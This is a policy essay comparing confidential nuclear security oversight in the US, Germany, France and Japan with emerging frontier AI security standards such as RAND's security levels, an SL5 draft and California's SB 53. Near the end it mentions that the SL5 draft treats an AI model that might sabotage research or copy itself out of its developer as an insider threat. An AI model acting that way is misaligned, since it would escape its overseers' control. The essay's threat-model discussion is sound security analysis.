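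Two of Public Citizen's main arguments, as shown in the headings of its brief, were that the NRC had not adequately explained how it decides what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against, and that this limit unlawfully reduced the public's protection because of cost. In 2006, GAO had made a criticism similar to the first argument.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009) began with the history. Studies after September 11 had found that nuclear plants were not designed to withstand a large airliner and that in the worst case a crash could lead to a meltdown, though only if several failures happened at once, many of them dependent on the particular plant. The NRC had ordered plants to prepare ways of limiting the damage from large fires and explosions. Its engineering studies of a limited number of plants had then found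 that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

The NRC gave two reasons why the public was adequately protected even though the DBT excluded aircraft. Other federal agencies were responsible for stopping an attack, through measures such as airport screening and air defence, and licensees had to limit the consequences if a plane got through.

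The legal test made these reasons hard to overturn. The law requires "adequate protection" but does not define it, and earlier courts had held that it allows some risk and leaves much to the NRC's technical judgement. The judges could not substitute their own view of the danger, and could intervene only if the NRC had relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or given an explanation that contradicted the evidence or was wholly implausible. They could also uphold a decision that was not perfectly clear if they could follow the agency's reasoning.

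On July 24, 2009, the court rejected the challenge, though one of the three judges, Sidney Thomas, dissented in part. The judges had reviewed the NRC's reasons for a public exclusion, and those reasons did not depend on disclosing the restricted threat. The decision therefore does not mean they thought the DBT was strong enough.

Public argument did have some effect on new plants. During the 2005 vote, Commissioner Gregory Jaczko asked the staff to seek comments on designing future reactors to withstand an aircraft crash. In February 2009 the NRC announced a rule that requires applicants for new reactors to assess how well their designs could avoid or limit the effects of a large airliner's impact. The NRC still classed such an attack as beyond the DBT.

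### Closed hearings at Diablo Canyon

Mothers for Peace was fighting a separate case over a store for spent fuel at Diablo Canyon. The NRC had refused to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review of the store because it considered the possibility "remote and speculative". In 2006 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the NRC. The Los Angeles Times' *Review of Terrorist Threat to Reactor Ordered* quotes Judge Thomas, who wrote that the court found that position hard to reconcile with the NRC's "top to bottom" security review against the same threat.

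The NRC then wrote a supplementary assessment and concluded that it did not need to prepare a full environmental impact statement. Mothers for Peace wanted to contest that conclusion, but some of the information behind it was sensitive. The NRC refused the group's proposal for a closed hearing, in which the group could have seen the information and argued about it without making it public.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit considered whether the NRC had to share information in a closed hearing if the Freedom of Information Act exempted it from public release. Mothers for Peace argued that both the environmental law and the Atomic Energy Act required such a hearing. The court disagreed, holding that the NRC's refusal was not arbitrary or otherwise contrary to law, according to ELR's digest, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011).

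Judge Thomas, who wrote the 2006 opinion requiring the NRC to consider terrorism, also wrote this one, which allowed the NRC to keep its critics from seeing the sensitive part of the result. A closed hearing would have met the usual objection to disclosure, that attackers would read the information. Information could still have leaked, and the NRC would have had to vet the participants, but NEI and two states had already read restricted drafts of the DBT guidance under such conditions. The NRC may still grant access to people who take part in its hearings, but the ruling left it free to refuse in a case like this one.

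### The Brunsbüttel judgment

A German court treated secret evidence very differently. In 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a spent fuel store next to the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant. A neighbour challenged the licence, arguing that the store was not protected well enough against terrorists. The Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig dismissed the case, but in 2008 the Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, ruled that neighbours could sue over protection against attacks and sent the case back.

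On June 19, 2013, the Schleswig court annulled the licence. It found that the licensing office had not adequately investigated and assessed the deliberate crash of a very large airliner, such as the Airbus A380, or an attack with modern armour-piercing weapons. The court did not find that the store was unsafe.

The licensing office had withheld some of its security documents, so it could not rely on them to show that its investigation had been thorough. German authorities can refuse to give a court documents that must stay secret, and a special panel of judges can inspect the documents privately to decide whether the refusal is justified. If it is, the court hearing the main case has to decide without them, because it may not base its judgment on evidence that one side cannot see.

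The annulment the residents had won became final in January 2015, when the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal. The fuel was already in the store and there was nowhere else to put it, so the state's nuclear regulator allowed it to stay while the operator applied for a new licence.

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to include a principle that German courts had already recognised, that the executive is responsible for assessing the threat and deciding what protection it requires. Courts can still check whether the authorities investigated properly and avoided arbitrary conclusions, but they should not substitute their own judgement of the threat. This moved the written law closer to the American approach, in which judges examine an agency's reasoning but leave the technical decision to the agency.

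### Who bears the cost of missing evidence

In the 2009 American case, the restricted details made little difference to the outcome because the dispute was about a public exclusion, which the NRC could defend with public reasons. In the 2011 case, secrecy disadvantaged the residents, who had to challenge the NRC's conclusion without seeing the sensitive information behind it. At Brunsbüttel, it disadvantaged the licensing office, which could not use its secret documents to defend the licence.

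The German approach gives an authority a reason to publish as much as it safely can, or to write a public explanation that justifies its decision without the secret files. The American approach gives an authority less reason to do so, because withholding details doesn't count against it. But the German approach can lead a court to annul a licence even when the withheld documents would have shown that the authority had done its work properly. Outsiders cannot know whether that happened at Brunsbüttel.

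Residents cannot learn from either approach whether the protection is adequate. Someone independent would have to read the secret documents to determine that, as GAO did for Congress in 2006. The closed hearing that Mothers for Peace requested would have let a critic test the evidence. Unlike an audit, it would also have given the people living near the plant a representative at the hearing.

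## 2007 to 2021: failures that confidential oversight missed or kept from view

Judges can examine how a regulator reached a decision, but inspectors check whether a plant's guards are awake and its alarms work, mostly in confidence. Between 2007 and 2021, the public learned of security failures at Peach Bottom and Y-12 in the United States, at several French plants, and at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan. Official inquiries followed, and the overseers of the American and Japanese sites turned out to have had much of the information already. In France, members of parliament couldn't establish how serious the problem was because the relevant documents were secret.

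### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In 2007 a contractor, Wackenhut, supplied the guards at Exelon's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In late March a former Wackenhut security manager gave the NRC's inspectors at the plant a letter on behalf of guards who feared retaliation for complaining themselves. He wrote that guards worn out by overtime and twelve-hour shifts were napping on duty and covering for each other, and that Exelon knew. He suggested covert checks, including cameras in the guard towers and in the room where guards wait between patrols. He also asked the NRC not to contact him or tell either company about the letter.

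The NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, later found that NRC officials had decided the letter raised no immediate safety issue, partly because the agency had looked into similar complaints in 2005 and not confirmed them. On April 30 they sent Exelon a summary and asked it to investigate. They left out the claim that guards woke each other for radio checks and the suggestion to watch the waiting room. NRC inspectors began a routine security inspection at Peach Bottom that same day, but the regional office didn't ask them to look into the letter.

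Exelon replied a month later that it could not confirm the allegations. Its investigators had interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team that turned out to be sleeping, and had not visited the waiting room. An NRC inspector doubted that some of the checks Exelon described could catch a sleeping guard. He phoned the plant about one of those checks and accepted the answer, and the NRC closed the file on August 22.

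By then a guard had secretly filmed his colleagues. The Sun Journal reported that he did so in June because of the lack of response to the letter. NRC inspectors found that he had filmed four times between March and August, so he may have started before the agency had time to respond. His video showed ten inattentive guards from one team.

On September 10 a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told the NRC about the video. Officials met that day and classed the matter as a potentially significant safety issue, although they didn't see the video until September 20 and the reporter had given them fewer details than the letter contained. The prospect of a broadcast therefore seems to have affected their judgement, but a claim to have video is also stronger evidence than a letter from someone who refuses to be contacted.

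Two reviews within the agency disagreed about how badly the staff had handled the letter. The inspector general found that the staff had ignored their own guidance against sending complaints about a company's management to that company. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) concluded that the staff had followed the process for two of the three complaints but should have examined Exelon's response to the third more thoroughly. The review team doubted that further steps would have exposed the problem.

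Some evidence supports that doubt. Guards still denied knowing about sleeping colleagues when NRC inspectors interviewed them after the video surfaced, which suggests that more interviews would have achieved little. That reasoning doesn't apply to the cameras the former manager had proposed. He also told the inspector general that he would have named guards willing to confirm his account if the NRC had contacted him despite his request.

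The weakness was that the NRC relied on Exelon to investigate itself. One inspector explained that the agency lacked the resources to routinely verify what companies told it in response to complaints. Security inspections had found nothing, so publishing their results would not have helped.

The NRC became more open once the video was public. It held a meeting near the plant on October 9 and attached the November inspection report to a letter answering questions about the case (NRC, 2007). In December it reported a finding provisionally rated worse than green and withheld only one attachment. This was far more than its routine cover letters disclosed.

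Exelon dismissed Wackenhut and employed the guards itself. According to the news report *Agency missed sleeping guards*, Exelon also put cameras in the waiting room, as the letter had suggested, and rotated guards during shifts. In March 2008 six NRC inspectors returned to find out whether security staff felt able to report problems. The agency's spokeswoman told the Washington Examiner that the inspectors had found nothing else alarming.

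Other companies could learn from Peach Bottom without seeing anyone's security plan. Long shifts, inactivity and fear of managers are problems at any guarded site, and an attacker learns little from a description of them.

### The protesters at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns it and oversees its security through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), so the NRC has no role. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012.

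Early on July 28, 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex and defaced the outside of the building that holds its highly enriched uranium, but did not get inside. The break-in led to arrests and a criminal investigation, so the Department of Energy (DOE) couldn't have kept it quiet. A month later, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) explained the breach.

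The alarms had worked, but guards responded slowly and some mistook the noise for night-time maintenance. One camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Another device, which would probably have revealed the intruders earlier, was also faulty, and staff didn't know for how long.

Contractors and federal officials had received a daily list of all the faulty equipment at the site, but neither group worked out what the faults meant in combination. The contractor made up for broken devices with temporary measures, such as sending a guard to check. Federal officials told the inspector general that under NNSA's system, in which contractors largely assessed themselves, they could not press for repairs while such measures were in place.

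Senior NNSA officials considered Y-12 one of their best sites. Since at least 2010, its quarterly reports had described its security systems and guards as performing well, but local federal staff had based these reports on the contractors' own assessments. A separate review in May 2012 had found that the site was highly likely to detect intruders. The alarms did detect the intruders on July 28, but the review had covered only the alarm system.

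Publishing summary ratings would therefore have made things worse at Y-12, because the assessments behind them were unreliable. Residents would have read that the site was among the best in the country, while the evidence against that was in the daily list of faults, which no government could safely publish.

Officials at Pantex, a Texas weapons plant in the same organisation as Y-12, already treated cameras as critical equipment, and department rules required work on critical repairs to begin within 24 hours. Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category, and moved them up within a day of the break-in. NNSA policy set no deadline for repairs, which probably contributed to the backlog.

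Money was also a problem, as NNSA had told the site in December 2011 to plan for less security funding. The guard contractor reduced patrols and was preparing to cut 70 staff, but dropped that plan after the break-in. NNSA then made one contractor responsible for both the guards and the equipment, a responsibility two had previously shared, and asked the main contractor to explain why it should not lose its contract. The site repaired most of its critical equipment and added barriers.

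The DOE Office of Inspector General described in a second report how, during the inspection that followed, an inspector noticed a copy of a written test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. A sample of guards was due to take the test the next day, and officials suspended and rewrote it. According to the Associated Press, the questions had circulated widely among the guards, and the inspector general thought that similar leaks at other sites might have gone undiscovered. If so, the department's earlier test results may have overstated what guards knew by an amount that nobody can now determine.

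### French intrusions and defence secrecy

Greenpeace has often entered French nuclear sites to argue that they are vulnerable. On October 10, 2017, the group gave seven officials responsible for nuclear security an expert report on the danger to spent fuel pools, according to Mélenchon's parliamentary question *Sureté des centrales nucléaires* (2017). Activists entered the grounds of the Cattenom plant that month and of the Cruas plant in November. The government did not answer the question until April 2018.

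France's National Assembly set up a committee of inquiry early in 2018. The report by its rapporteur, Barbara Pompili, recorded 14 attempted intrusions by Greenpeace in thirty years, affecting every operator (*Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête*, 2018). Some witnesses played these down, saying that the group telephoned in advance and so met a weaker response, but several defence and security officials told the committee that activists called only once they had arrived.

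The intrusions show that unarmed people could get past the outer defences. They don't show whether an armed group could have reached and destroyed vital equipment, because guards may hold back against people they recognise as protesters. The interior ministry warned that real attackers could pose as activists and that repeated protests might make police slower to react. The concern is reasonable, but in raising it the ministry also admitted that guards may find it hard to tell protesters from attackers in time.

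The committee could not answer the important question of how well the inner defences would hold. It heard 83 witnesses under oath and held four of its 43 hearings in private, but French law barred it from demanding official documents that contained defence secrets. Pompili reported that, for this reason, the committee could not verify the tests of the spent fuel pools' resistance to attack.

Members of the committee were blunter when they later proposed changing the law. In *Proposition de loi tendant à la création d'une délégation parlementaire*, Pompili, Christophe and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had often had to settle for reassuring words without tangible evidence. At the start of 2015, 413,235 people in France held security clearances, about one in 160. The energy ministry held half of all "secret défense" documents, but being a deputy did not entitle anyone to see them.

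The government's reason was constitutional as well as practical. Clearing a deputy would require the executive to run a background check on someone whose job is to supervise the executive. Claire Landais, who headed the government's defence and national security secretariat, told the committee that she understood its difficulty, but that only a new law could give members access.

The 2019 bill would have spared members the background check by granting them access automatically with the post. Five deputies and five senators would have been able to see security plans, test results and incident reports, and to inspect sites. They would have published a yearly report containing no secrets. France had created a similar body for the intelligence services in 2007. The proposed group could have done some of the work that GAO did in the United States in 2006, and its members, unlike auditors, would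 have answered to voters.

EDF, which runs the French power plants, supported the idea. One of its directors, Dominique Minière, told the committee in March 2018 that EDF could go much further in explaining its protection to cleared members of parliament. Secrecy also stops a company from answering its critics. In July, EDF published *Rapport de la commission de l'Assemblée nationale sur la sûreté* (2018), a list of what it considered inaccuracies in the committee's work.

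In its December 2017 presentation *Rapport Sécurité nucléaire*, Greenpeace accepted that a public debate must not reveal flaws to an attacker, but complained that the authorities systematically invoked defence secrecy. An organisation that can't see the evidence or question officials about it has a stronger reason to trespass at nuclear sites.

The inquiry made 33 recommendations, including more police at nuclear sites and less reliance on subcontractors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Foreign operators could use these recommendations, but neither they nor the committee could learn which French defences had worked or failed against the intruders.

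### Broken detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a nuclear plant in Japan's Niigata Prefecture, belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owns the Fukushima Daiichi plant that melted down in 2011. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had given permission to restart two of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's reactors when two security failures came to light.

On September 20, 2020, an operator who could not find his identity card took a colleague's and used it to enter the main control room. Guards noticed that he didn't look like the photograph but let him through. TEPCO discovered this the next day and told the NRA, which in February 2021 rated the failure white on a colour scale like the American one. Investigators traced the failure to a belief that employees could not be a threat. Some contract guards also said they were reluctant to challenge anyone because TEPCO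 staff had complained about them in the past.

The second failure was more serious. In January 2021 a contractor accidentally damaged intrusion detection equipment, and the NRA told TEPCO to check the rest. TEPCO reported malfunctions at twelve other locations and later at three more, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. The NRA concluded that repairs had taken too long and that the substitute measures were ineffective. In March it gave the failure its most serious rating, red.

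The NRA had been receiving reports of these faults for years. TEPCO said in its *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021) that staff had notified the regulator of each failure by email or fax and had sent monthly reports that included the substitute measures. When the NRA did not object, they assumed it was satisfied. TEPCO had an interest in spreading the blame, but its account is specific enough that the NRA could have contradicted it if it were false.

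The NRA and TEPCO differed over what the staff believed. The NRA said that security staff knew the substitute measures were ineffective and did nothing, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO reported that most members of the plant's security group thought the measures were adequate, but that some of the guards watching the screens had had doubts since about early 2019. Both could be right if the NRA was referring to the guards. Either way, people at the plant had noticed the problem about two years before the regulator acted.

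Cost cutting had made repairs slower. TEPCO cut its spending on equipment leases from about 1.34 billion yen in fiscal 2015 to 130 million in fiscal 2020, and bought some of the ageing equipment instead. The maintenance contractor warned head office that quality might suffer. After TEPCO reduced the maintenance contract, the contractor cut its team from six people to three and began sending technicians from Tokyo. Staff at the plant then tended to wait until several devices had failed before ordering repairs.

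Staff from other TEPCO sites also pointed out the slow repairs in fiscal 2015, and internal auditors noted them in fiscal 2017 but did not urge the plant to speed up. At a 2019 meeting between the NRA and the power companies, participants heard that substitute measures with too few guards were unacceptable. Security managers shared these points among themselves but did not present them to the plant's director as important.

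This weakens the assumption that confidential sharing between operators is enough. People entitled to know the details passed the lesson to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in time, but managers there did not act on it. International peer review also depends on managers' willingness to listen.

TEPCO's public summary shows how much a company can disclose about a serious weakness after repairing it. It gives other power companies' repair times as ratios to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's, which were by far the longest, but not in days. It also shows that the plant had about two and a half times as many equipment failures as Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO site, and three local maintenance engineers to Fukushima Daini's five. An attacker would gain little from these comparisons, but managers at other plants could check their own figures against them.

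The NRA instructed TEPCO to set up an independent committee, which tested the company's explanation. A former senior prosecutor chaired the committee, and it had access to all the security information. It interviewed 29 people, including TEPCO's president, and surveyed about 4,000 staff. TEPCO chose and paid the committee's members, so they were less independent than a parliamentary body would be, but they saw documents that the French deputies could not.

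On April 14, 2021, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) barred TEPCO from moving or loading fuel at the plant, which delayed the restart. It lifted the ban in December 2023. By September 2021, TEPCO reported that it was restoring every failed device within a day. According to its *FY 2021 Annual Report*, the NRA also decided to station security officers at its regional offices, with a confidential network linking them to headquarters. It also planned to send operators information notices modelled on the NRC's, although it did not tie this decision to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

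### What the known failures leave out

These cases are a poor guide to how often confidential oversight fails, because of how they became public. The guard at Peach Bottom and the protesters at Y-12 and in France wanted attention, which a thief or saboteur studying the same weaknesses would have avoided. Guards who slept at a plant where nobody filmed them would not appear in the record either.

The known cases also leave out failures that regulators found early and corrected, since most of the details stay secret. As a result, they exaggerate the proportion of problems that inspectors miss. They also understate the total number of problems, because they exclude those that nobody has found. An outsider cannot calculate how far these two errors offset each other.

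How much the public learns about security failures varies by country. In the United States, inspectors general publish reports, and Japan's regulator publishes its ratings. A state that publishes neither, and whose press cannot investigate, might have no publicly known failures.

Secrecy also leaves no evidence when it works, since a group that gave up on attacking a plant because it could not find out how strong the defences were would have no reason to announce it. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is the best example of how secrecy might have helped. World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart* reported that the plant had poorly covered gaps in its detection system for long periods, and that TEPCO found no sign that anyone had entered through them. Potential intruders may not have known about the gaps, but it is equally possible that nobody was trying to get in.

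Secrecy about the broken equipment at Y-12 did not keep the protesters out. They may have been lucky, or willing to try without knowing what security they would face. Hiding a weakness probably deters careful attackers more than reckless ones, and none of these four cases involved a careful attacker.

### The case for confidential inspection

Regulators argue that their inspectors do find problems and make companies correct them. In a letter to two senators, NRC (2008) said that it reviewed every case of inattentive guards that it or a company identified, assessed how serious it was, and took enforcement action where necessary. The findings counted in its yearly reports to Congress support the general claim.

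The NRC also argued in public that plants rely on layers of protection, so one sleeping guard does not put a whole plant at risk. This is true of a single guard, but it is less reassuring when ten guards on one team are inattentive, because fatigue or bad management can weaken several layers at once. At Y-12, the cameras, the alarm response and the federal supervision also failed together.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is the strongest case in the regulators' favor. After one device was damaged, the NRA asked about all the others, found further losses going back to 2018, and stopped the plant from operating until TEPCO had improved. It did this without being forced to by journalists or protesters. But it took an accident for the NRA to look closely at faults that TEPCO had already reported to it.

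These cases show that a regulator can get results once it takes a problem seriously, but not how often it does so unprompted, because each inquiry began with a failure that was already known. None of the inquiries had an independent team with full access inspect randomly chosen sites and compare its findings with the regulator's own list, which is what measuring this would require. If such a team found many problems that were missing from the list, or that had been on it for years, confidential inspection would be working badly.

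## 2024 to 2026: how frontier AI security requirements are being written

Researchers have published proposals for frontier AI security, agencies are drafting voluntary standards, and a few laws require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, to describe their own precautions. Most of this work dates from 2024 or later. No American regulator approves these developers' security plans or stages mock attacks on their data centres.

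### What a thief or saboteur would want

Thieves' main target at a frontier developer is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, examined how to protect them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, so a thief with the weights would avoid almost all of that expense.

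Because many of the model's safeguards are in the weights themselves, the thief could also strip them out and distribute an unrestricted version, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

Weights differ from uranium in ways that affect how to guard them. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can recover every copy afterwards. But frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes them slow to smuggle out over a network.

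Training methods are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee could pass one on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways of stealing them and proposes five levels of protection, adapted from RAND's earlier work on weights.

The computing sites also need protection, because an attacker might want to damage a model rather than steal it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists poisoning or sabotage of a training run among the main dangers.

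### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the site.

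The experts scored how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one category of attacker and all weaker ones. A defence against a method usually goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the methods were probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so defences designed only for those methods are unnecessary below SL4.

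| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Examples of controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
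| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, integrity tests for employees, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND was less confident about the top level than the table suggests. It defined an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and concluded that no developer could yet achieve it. Some of the necessary technology did not exist in usable form, and developers would probably need help from the national security community.

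The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

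RAND was able to publish the whole threat ladder without a secret annex partly because the levels don't describe any particular company's defences. A thief who reads them learns what a well-protected developer ought to have, but not which developers have it. RAND also left companies and governments to decide which level a given model needs.

The public therefore lacks different information about AI than about nuclear power, where the strength of the attacker is secret. Anyone can read RAND's descriptions of the attackers AI developers might face, but those descriptions don't show which attackers a particular developer must be able to stop, or could stop.

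A little secret information influenced RAND's list, which includes a few methods without public evidence because several experts testified that attackers had used them. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A list based only on published cases would have underestimated these attackers, but readers have to trust the experts about the methods without public evidence.

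RAND also accepted that developers have information about threats and defences that they cannot responsibly share. One of the SL4 controls is to designate which details of the weight security system are sensitive, which is similar in purpose to the American category of Safeguards Information. But RAND warned that if each company decided everything internally, one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect people far outside the company.

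### Four ways to enforce security

RAND's levels are not binding. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to learn how to get AI developers to adopt strong security. The successful systems had a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for breaking the rules. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security.

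The researchers then described four options for AI and rated each one.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

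These ratings are the researchers' judgements about systems that do not exist yet. The reasoning is plausible, since a company can stay out of a voluntary system if it finds the requirements too expensive, and the system's designers have to take that into account.

The first option resembles the NRC's system. Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce, and developers of high-risk models would submit security plans to it for approval. The institute would inspect the developers and run its own penetration tests, in which authorized specialists try to break into a system. It could suspend a developer's operations and publicly identify developers that broke the rules.

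Mitch and colleagues left the choice of approach open. They thought strict government enforcement might be justified if officials believed frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements would suit a more moderate view of the risk. The nuclear industry never had as much choice, because governments were already licensing reactors when they began to regulate security.

### The American standards effort

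So far the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. According to a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead the work, with industry taking part. NIST writes technical standards for the federal government and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

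In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined whether widely used security standards met the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that the standards worked well for ordinary data centres but were not written with this use in mind.

Most standards, for instance, focus on data entering and leaving a building, but the heavy traffic in a training cluster runs between the processors, too fast to inspect practically. Long training runs also save regular checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that let engineers resume after a fault. A checkpoint is as portable as the finished weights, but the foundation found that existing standards don't adequately cover the systems that store checkpoints.

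The foundation recommended starting from an existing NIST catalogue of security controls and adding an "overlay", a supplement that changes or tightens the controls for a particular use. In the meantime, developers have to improvise, and even if two of them did it well, an outsider would have no common standard for comparing them.

### A standard for the strongest attackers

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) used the overlay method in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft dated March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Security specialists from frontier developers, government and data centre companies contributed. The people who agreed to be acknowledged include the deputy head of information security at Anthropic and the head of information security at OpenAI, though this does not mean that they endorse the whole draft.

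The draft says developers should prepare for operations comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Unlike the number of attackers in the DBT, these figures are only a rough measure of effort, and they wouldn't show a state with those resources how to get past a particular defence.

Under the draft, developers would train and run their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building, where computers would run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on the connection would restrict how fast data could leave. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to copy, so the limit could slow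 a thief even if every other defence failed.

This limit would also slow the developer. Staff would have to move larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. They list the problem as an open question and ask for evidence that could change the requirement.

It is also unclear whether companies can vet their own staff well enough. The draft proposes five levels of employee trustworthiness as the strongest practical private substitute for government clearances. The top two levels include interviews with the employee and their references. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may also need government involvement, perhaps through classified contracts or new legislation.

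The draft adapts published government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility. That is a much weaker check than the NRC's approval of a licensee's security plan, though a government or independent assessor could later take over approval.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also addresses the possibility that an AI model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. It treats such a model as a kind of insider threat that many of the same defences would help to contain, but leaves specific measures to later versions.

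The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and secure processors. It is not a requirement and does not commit any developer to SL5.

RAND has also studied how to let customers use a model that needs SL5 protection. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with devices that let data pass in only one direction.

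### The government's draft

NIST published its own first draft in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers only the computing environment. A related project covers fences, buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff, and the paper describes the framework for the whole site as "an ongoing effort".

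The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and CAISI's framework for AI data centres. It shows that several groups are working on the problem and that the government has not yet produced the complete standard the White House called for a year earlier.

NIST asked for comments on its draft by September 25 and warned that it might have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC kept the comments on its 2022 DBT guide secret. NIST can be more open because its draft is voluntary and describes types of weakness common to many data centres. A binding standard with details about attackers would be harder to discuss in public.

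### What developers have promised

Many developers publish frameworks that describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists the security of model weights as a common element. In 2024 RAND observed that such frameworks had not yet set out concrete security measures.

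Later versions are more specific, though in different ways. Google DeepMind's version recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's security levels, starting at SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and rising for models that could speed up or automate AI research. This gives outsiders a public standard for judging security, although RAND designed its lists of controls as a rough guide, not a pass-or-fail test.

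In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR included, Anthropic promised to protect certain models against groups such as organised criminals and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, but the example shows that a developer can disclose which attackers it does not expect to stop.

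OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists types of control, including restricted access, monitoring and independent audits, but does not rank the attackers they should stop. A reader might not be able to tell from the list whether these controls would be enough against a state attacker.

All three documents describe what a company intends to do. They do not include results from tests of the defences, not even industry-wide totals like the NRC's count of failed mock attacks.

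### What the law makes developers disclose

California made some of these frameworks compulsory in January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The state does not set a required level of security or specify which attackers developers must be able to stop.

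Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what they need to protect. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could examine it later. But no official routinely reads the missing passages to judge whether the removals were justified.

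Developers must report certain serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a model and quietly used it for its own research, the developer might never have to report the theft. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state from January 2027.

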